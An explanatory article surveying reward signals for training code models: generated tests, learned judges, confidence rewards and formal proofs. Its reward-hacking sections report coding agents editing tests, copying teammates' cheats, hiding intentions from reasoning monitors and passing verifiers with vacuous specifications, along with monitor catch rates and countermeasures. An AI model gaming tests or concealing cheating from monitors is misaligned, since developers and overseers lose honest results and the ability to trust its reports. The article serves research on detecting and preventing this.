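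The trusted tests also label each program as correct or wrong, and these labels determine the reward for a generated test. If all the correct programs pass the generated test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails it, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. Suppose a batch contains three copies of version A and one each of B and C.

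| Generated test | Programs that pass | Reward for the test |
|---|---|---|
| `total(0) == 0` | A, B and C | 0 |
| `total(3) == 6` | B and C | +3 |
| `total(3) == 3` | A | −3 |

The test that shares version A's mistake gets the lowest reward, even though most of the programs pass it. This requires at least one correct program in the batch, since otherwise nothing shows that the test is wrong. It also depends on the trusted tests. If they included only `total(0)`, all five programs would pass and be labeled correct, and every generated test would get a reward of 0.

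Wang and colleagues derive this reward from a simple model of best-of-N sampling, in which the winner is the program that passes the most generated tests. Let u be the probability that a generated test is correct, a the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the probability that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. On average, a correct program then passes more tests than a wrong one by

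μ = u × (1 − a) − (1 − u) × b

per test. If μ is positive, enough tests will almost always favour the correct program. This can work even if most tests are wrong. With u = 0.3, a = 0.4 and b = 0.15, μ is 0.18 − 0.105 = 0.075, because incorrect tests rarely happen to match incorrect programs. But if the tests and programs share their mistakes, and b rises to 0.5, μ falls to −0.17. More tests would then make the choice worse.

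CURE raised the share of correct tests from two Qwen2.5 models by an average of 37.8 percentage points, single-attempt coding accuracy by 5.3 points and best-of-16 accuracy by 9.0 points. Rewarding a test for accepting all correct programs worked less well, because a test that accepts every program also earns that reward. The simpler reward left a at 42.2% and b at 14.7%, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% for the full reward.

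Wang and colleagues then used a trained 4-billion-parameter test writer to supply all the rewards for another model, and the gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. That test writer had learned from trusted tests and didn't change during the experiment, so the result doesn't show that a coder and a test writer could safely train each other with no trusted information. Wang and colleagues name training without labelled data as a future direction.

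#### UTRL

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) relies on a trusted solution to each problem instead of trusted tests. Its method, UTRL, trains two models in turn. It first runs each generated test on the trusted solution and ignores any test the solution fails. UTRL therefore ignores the test `total(3) == 3`, however many programs pass it.

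The test writer's main reward is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. A smaller reward for valid tests discourages the test writer from guessing outputs, and a minimum number of tests stops it from earning that reward with one trivial case. The coder's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. As the coder improves, the test writer has to find subtler mistakes.

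This filter removes incorrect tests, but a trusted solution can't show which tests are missing. If the coder mishandles an edge case that the test writer never covers, the program still earns full reward. CURE's trusted tests might catch the mistake. UTRL would also inherit any mistake in the trusted solution, and the EvalPlus audit found that reference solutions can be wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 945 contest problems. They had Qwen3-8B write 32 programs for each problem and chose the one that passed the most generated tests.

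| Source of the tests | Chosen programs that were correct |
|---|---|
| No selection | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after UTRL | 14.9% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 20.3% |

The trained coder reached a pass@1 of 15.3%, almost as high as the 15.9% it reached with the dataset's own tests as the reward. With tests from GPT-4o, it stayed below 12%. In a comparison that used the same starting model and number of problems, UTRL's tests selected a correct program 14.1% of the time and CURE's 9.7%. But scores from the two sets of tests correlated about equally well with scores from the benchmark's tests (0.59 and 0.58). Lee and colleagues found no notable improvement from a third round of UTRL.

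### Reward hacking

Version A passes `total(0)` by accident, since nothing in it depends on the test. Reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A coding agent can edit the tests, write a program that recognises the tested inputs, or interfere with the code that compares the answers. Accidents and hacks aren't always easy to tell apart, because a general formula that happens to fit the tests could be an honest error. A test-based reward is the same for an accident, a hack and a correct solution, so reinforcement learning strengthens all three.

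Earlier experiments with rewards for passing public tests produced models that stored the expected answers. The ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

#### Tests that contradict the instructions

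An ordinary benchmark can't easily separate hacks from solutions, because both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. It takes problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and uses a language model to change their tests. In the "one-off" version, one expected output is wrong, as if the sum task required `total(3)` to be 7. In the "conflicting" version, two tests demand different results for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the problem description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any that are wrong. Any pass therefore violates the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats.

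GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench tasks involve many files, and the agents had more tools for them, which gave them more ways to cheat. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

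These rates measure how often the models cheat when they can't pass the tests honestly. A model that cheats on half of such tasks may rarely cheat on ordinary ones, where it can also pass by solving the problem. But in reinforcement learning, a problem whose tests reject correct solutions creates the same situation, and those tests reward only the rollouts that cheat or guess what the tests expect.

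#### Cheating that spreads between agents

More recent models can behave very differently alone and in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on one-off LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. All agents had instructions not to cheat.

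Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. Adding one sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests raised this rate to 44%. The next table shows how often agents cheated when the record included teammates' accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

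Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5.

Agents seem to treat the label "accepted" as permission to copy code. They often mentioned the label in their reasoning, and they copied the same code less often when it was labeled "rejected" or had no label. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that every correct program fails, which probably explains why many copied rejected cheats too.

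Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

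Whether an agent keeps cheating seems to depend on how much of the earlier conversation it can still see. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The experimenter planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task had the same kind of faulty test, so the rates may differ in ordinary work.

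#### Wider misbehaviour after training

The agents in Vaid's experiments had fixed parameters, so a new conversation removed most of the effect. But reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that learned to hack rewards in the company's coding environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that these models then also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the coding tasks.

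Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a follow-up outside a company's production setting and published their code. As their title indicates, they found some of the same effect. One possible explanation is that rewarding a hack strengthens both the specific trick and a general tendency to disregard what the user or developer wanted. If so, a weak test suite can do harm that no coding benchmark would reveal.

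### Countermeasures and their measured effects

Clearer instructions can help a great deal, but not reliably. Zhong and colleagues compared loose instructions with strict ones that told the model to stop if a test contradicted the description. They also tried giving agents a phrase they could use to end the task and ask for human help.

| Countermeasure | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
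|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, conflicting SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for help | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for help | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The way out reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, though it also raised the average success rate on the ordinary ones from 80% to 83%.

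Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, partly because an agent that can't see an altered test can't know which wrong answer would pass. It also lowered honest performance, since agents could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests visible but read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but other kinds of cheating remained possible. In reinforcement learning, developers can combine visible tests with hidden ones that decide the reward, as in the experiments where models learned to use feedback. Over many training steps, a model can still learn what the hidden tests miss, because every reward carries some information about them.

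In teams of agents, Vaid found that rejecting one agent's cheat did not stop others from cheating if they could still read it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, a note saying that an audit had reversed the decision lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was already labelled as accepted in the record. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, though the experiments did not test this.

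Developers can also have another model look for cheating. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Using a monitor's verdict as part of the reward also risks teaching the model to hide its cheating. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read the model's reasoning and training penalised the hacks it found. Under strong training pressure, the model kept hacking but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment can also develop when the penalty depends only on the model's final actions, and that it can carry over to tasks outside the training set.

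## Learned judges, model confidence and machine-checked proofs

Better tests help only where developers can run the program. Most real code depends on other packages, so it won't run alone in a sandbox, and tests can't measure whether working code is readable. Developers who need a reward for such code can train another model to judge it, or use the confidence of the model that wrote it. They can also require a proof of correctness, which applies to inputs the tests don't cover.

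### Reward models for code

A reward model reads a task and a program and returns a score. To train one, developers collect pairs of programs for the same task, mark one of each pair as better, and minimise

loss = −log σ( r(w) − r(l) )

where r(w) and r(l) are the scores of the better and the worse program. The loss has the same form as in DPO, with scores in place of changes in log-probability. Again only the difference matters, so a score means little except beside other scores for the same task.

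A reward model scores a program in one pass, without running it in a sandbox. It can reliably rank version B above version A only if it has learned from text what `range(1, n)` leaves out, so the semantic gap affects the reward model too.

*Themis: Training Robust Multilingual Code Reward Models* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) describes a family of judges with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. (They are unrelated to the test generator also called Themis.) The judges can score a program on any combination of five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. A judge scoring for speed, for instance, should rank version C above version B.

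Other ways to measure these qualities also have problems. Running times are noisy unless the trainer tightly controls the environment. Security scanners mostly look for known patterns in the code's text, and miss flaws that depend on other packages or on run-time behavior. Even correctness is hard to test for a single piece of code in Rust, Go or Swift, because these languages compile a whole module at once.

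Paul and colleagues collected more than 350,000 pairs of programs for training. They found pairs by taking changes that GitHub projects had merged and using the code before and after each change as the two programs. A commit that replaces `range(1, n)` with `range(1, n+1)` would give a pair about correctness, even if the file couldn't run on its own. A merged change is weaker evidence than a failed test, though, because it shows only that a maintainer accepted the new version, which may be faster but harder to read.

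Earlier benchmarks for code judges consisted of working and faulty Python programs from a few old problem collections. The new benchmark has about 8,900 pairs in eight languages. Paul and colleagues ran more than 50 existing reward models on it and found that the models had limited skill at judging anything except functional correctness. Their own judges improved with size, and training carried over well between programming languages. Training the judges on several criteria together made them more reliable and did not necessarily make them worse at judging correctness.

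#### From ranking pairs to training a coder

The benchmark measures the share of pairs that a judge ranks correctly, which can make a judge look better than it would be in use. Suppose a judge ranks 90% of pairs correctly and has to find the one correct program among 16. If the scores of correct and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width, the judge ranks the correct program first only about half the time, because any of the 15 wrong programs may score higher.

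Judging is even harder in reinforcement learning, because the coder keeps changing in whatever direction raises its score and can drift towards programs that the judge overrates. In the experiments on execution-grounded credit assignment, a teacher model's judgement was a poor reward, but that teacher was a general coding model, so a trained judge such as Themis might do better.

Paul and colleagues point out other weaknesses of learned judges. General-purpose language models tend to be poorly calibrated when they evaluate code without a reference solution. Models that predict the results of running code perform worse on programming languages with little training data. Judges that compare two programs at a time can produce inconsistent rankings, rating A above B, B above C, and C above A. Paul and colleagues suggest using reward models alongside execution, not in place of it.

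### Majority votes and confidence

A model can also judge its own answers. In mathematics, a trainer can sample 16 answers to a problem and reward the most common one, without knowing the right answer. This works when the model's errors are scattered over many numbers, because its correct answers all agree.

Correct programs don't agree in this way. Suppose a model writes eight programs for the sum task: three copies of version A, two of version B, one of version B with different variable names, and two of version C. If the trainer counts matching texts, A wins by three votes to two. If the trainer instead runs the programs on n = 3 and counts their outputs, 6 beats 3 by five votes to three.

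A vote on outputs needs no expected answers, but it still needs a sandbox and inputs that can reveal differences between the programs. On n = 0, for example, all eight programs would agree. No general method can decide for every pair of programs whether they agree on all inputs. The vote also rewards a mistake if most of the samples share it.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, left voting aside for this reason and tested four rewards that need no execution at all. Each one measures the model's confidence at every token and takes the average over the answer:

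- Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities of the possible next tokens are from being equal.
- Token entropy rewards a low entropy, which means that a few tokens have most of the probability.
- Trajectory entropy, despite its name, is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model wrote.
- Probability disparity is the gap between the two most likely tokens.

None of these measures contains information about what the program does. Suppose that after `range(1, n` a model gives 75% to the closing bracket and 25% to `+`, and gives every other token in the program a probability of 100%. The average log-probability is −0.01 for the faulty version A and −0.05 for version B, so A gets the higher reward. The other three measures depend only on the probabilities, not on the token chosen, so they give A and B the same score at this point.

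#### Early gains and collapse

Jin and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and trained it on 6,753 contest problems. With test rewards and GRPO, it solved 15.4% of a set of LiveCodeBench problems after 100 steps. With the token entropy reward, its score peaked higher, at 16.6% at step 30, but then declined. With the self-certainty reward, its score fell to 9.3% by step 200.

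By step 100, the average answer had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer under all four rewards, compared with 5,300 under GRPO. Working through a problem involves many uncertain tokens, so a model can raise its average confidence by reasoning less. In some other runs, the answers grew to the length limit and the model became almost certain of every token. The model's confidence rose for wrong programs as well as correct ones, so it became a poorer guide to correctness.

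The next table gives single-attempt scores on the same LiveCodeBench set for three models. The random reward had no connection with the answers.

| Model | GRPO with tests | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.1% | 17.1% | 15.5% |

(The 1.5B model had a higher token limit here than in the main experiment. The random score for the 7B model comes from an evaluation with a higher limit than the other two, which made little difference to GRPO.)

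For two of the models, rewarding confidence was hardly better than rewarding answers at random. But for Qwen3-4B, self-certainty beat test rewards by 7 points and kept its lead until training ended at step 105. On newer LiveCodeBench problems, however, the two were nearly equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%.

Jin and colleagues attribute the exception to sufficient model capacity. Size alone can't explain it, since the larger 7-billion-parameter model did badly. Qwen3-4B was much better at these problems than the other two models, so its most confident answers were probably right more often. It had also gained from simple self-distillation, which strengthens a model's existing preferences in a similar way. Shorter answers may also have helped it finish within the token limit. Its answers became less varied under the confidence rewards too, so it might still have collapsed in a longer run.

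Training on confidence might replace some testing early in a run. When the researchers trained the 1.5B model on self-certainty for 50 steps and then on tests for 40, it reached 15.1%, about the same as with tests throughout. When they trained it on self-certainty for 105 steps first, it reached only 12.0% after the same 40 steps with tests. A trainer has to switch before the collapse, which is hard to notice without some tests.

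### Specifications and proofs

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every allowed input, not just a tested sample. The specification is a description, in a formal language, of what the program must do. It usually includes a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. A proof shows that every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition.

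A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof checkers suit language models well. It doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again. The checker is small, which makes it much easier to trust than the model.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, version B looks like this:

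```dafny
method Total(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The precondition follows `requires` and the postcondition follows `ensures`. The two invariants are statements that hold before and after every pass through the loop. Dafny sends them to an automatic solver, which checks that they hold at the start, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends. If the loop stopped one number too early, as in version A, the last check would fail.

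#### What the proof covers

Versions B and C agree for every n of at least 0, so both satisfy this specification. For n = −3, version B returns 0 and version C returns 3. Without the precondition, only C would satisfy the same postcondition, and only B would satisfy one that defined the sum of an empty range as 0. A proof therefore shows that a program is correct relative to a particular specification, and somebody has to decide which specification expresses the task.

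That decision can go wrong if the precondition is too strict or the postcondition is too weak. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code in the proof language Lean, describes a task in which a number k may equal the number of distinct elements in a list, but a model's precondition required k to be smaller. A program could then fail on a valid input without violating its specification. If the postcondition for the sum program only required `s >= 0`, version A would pass, and so would a program that always returned 0.

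Proofs also take work. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, has eight times as many lines of proof as of compiler code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Dafny automates much of the work, but its users still have to write invariants and other hints, which few developers know how to do. If the hints are inadequate, the verifier will reject a correct program, so using it as a reward can cause many false failures.

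### The verifier's verdict as a reward

A trainer can use a verifier in place of a test suite in GRPO. In *Re:Form* (2025), the model receives a Dafny program and writes specifications for it, and one of the rewards depends on whether the verifier finds the specifications consistent with the code. This reward needs no human labels, but a specification can match code that does the task incorrectly. For example, the postcondition `2 * s == n * (n - 1)` accurately describes version A, which is faulty. The postcondition `true` is also consistent with every program, so this reward alone does not favor more informative specifications.

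Other projects train models to write the programs and proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training models on Dafny, first with one attempt per problem and then with several attempts and verifier feedback between them. For Lean, it uses a procedure that splits a proof into smaller goals. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) adds an audit of the submitted program and proof that can overrule the verifier. The audit excludes the model's reasoning, because penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

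An audit is needed because a model can easily satisfy a verifier without proving anything useful. Dafny has one annotation that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, and another that switches off verification for a piece of code. A model that writes its own specification needs neither annotation, since it can leave out the postcondition.

#### Verified programs that fail tests

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens without any training pressure. They rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. The middle columns give shares of the accepted programs, and the last column gives the share of all attempts.

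| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Had any postcondition | Referred to the separate specification | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 92% of the attempts, although only 55% passed the tests. For most of the accepted programs, it had checked basic properties such as termination but had no postcondition (a statement of what the output should be) to prove. The model probably followed the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition, and was not trying to cheat.

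Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading the 1.9% as the share of meaningful proofs. A postcondition can be good without mentioning the separate specification, or trivial even if it mentions it. The 5.3% is a safer figure, because a program with no postcondition has no proof of its output.

They also tested their own system, which rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also explain the failures. The system fully verified only 52% of its attempts on the easier set and 22% on the harder one.

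One can test the specification itself by turning its postcondition into a program and running it on outputs known to be right or wrong. For the sum task, a good postcondition accepts 6 for n = 3 and rejects 3, while `s >= 0` accepts both. Vempaty and colleagues included this check in an evaluation of the 1,316 programs on the harder set that were fully verified and had also passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed the whole evaluation, which also checked the preconditions. So even when a program works and has a valid proof, its specification often fails to express the task.

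A trainer who rewards verification should therefore keep the specification out of the model's control, or test the specification separately. Otherwise, the easiest way for the model to earn more reward may be to prove its code against a weaker specification.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The largest demonstration so far avoided much of this difficulty by proving properties that hardly depend on the task. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for finding crashes in open-source software by fuzzing.

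Fuzzing tries one input after another, using a small test program that passes each input to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted these test programs into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input could make the program fail. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

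EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test program never calls. They also don't rule out most wrong answers, so Version A, which never crashes, would pass.

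Even so, the attempt to prove these properties turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET, and Claude prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. This proof is closer to functional correctness, and it was possible because people had already written down in detail what the code should do.

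Anthropic used a trained model to write proofs here, so the project isn't evidence that rewarding proofs makes a model better at writing code. It does show that proofs may soon be much easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now choosing specifications, assumptions and models of the software. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in this view, but the results on weak specifications support it. They describe how Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software kit into Lean and found bugs that led to 16 fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about a translation applies to the original code only if the translation is accurate.

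### Which part of the gap each signal reaches

A proof can show that code meets its specification on all inputs, including untested ones, but not that the specification matches what the user wanted. A learned judge can help assess that match because its input can include the task description. It can also help assess readability and other qualities that tests and proofs usually don't cover. But its verdict is a prediction from text. A model's confidence adds no information about how the code behaves, and can at best make the model more consistent in what it already tends to get right.

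Some systems use one of these signals to check another. Running a postcondition on known outputs, for example, uses tests to check a specification. Vempaty and colleagues describe AxDafny, another system for writing verified code, which looks for missing and trivially true postconditions and then has a language model review the result for other kinds of cheating. The review might reveal that the sum program's specification doesn't mention negative numbers, but the person who asked for the program must still decide whether `total(-3)` should return 0, return 3 or be forbidden.
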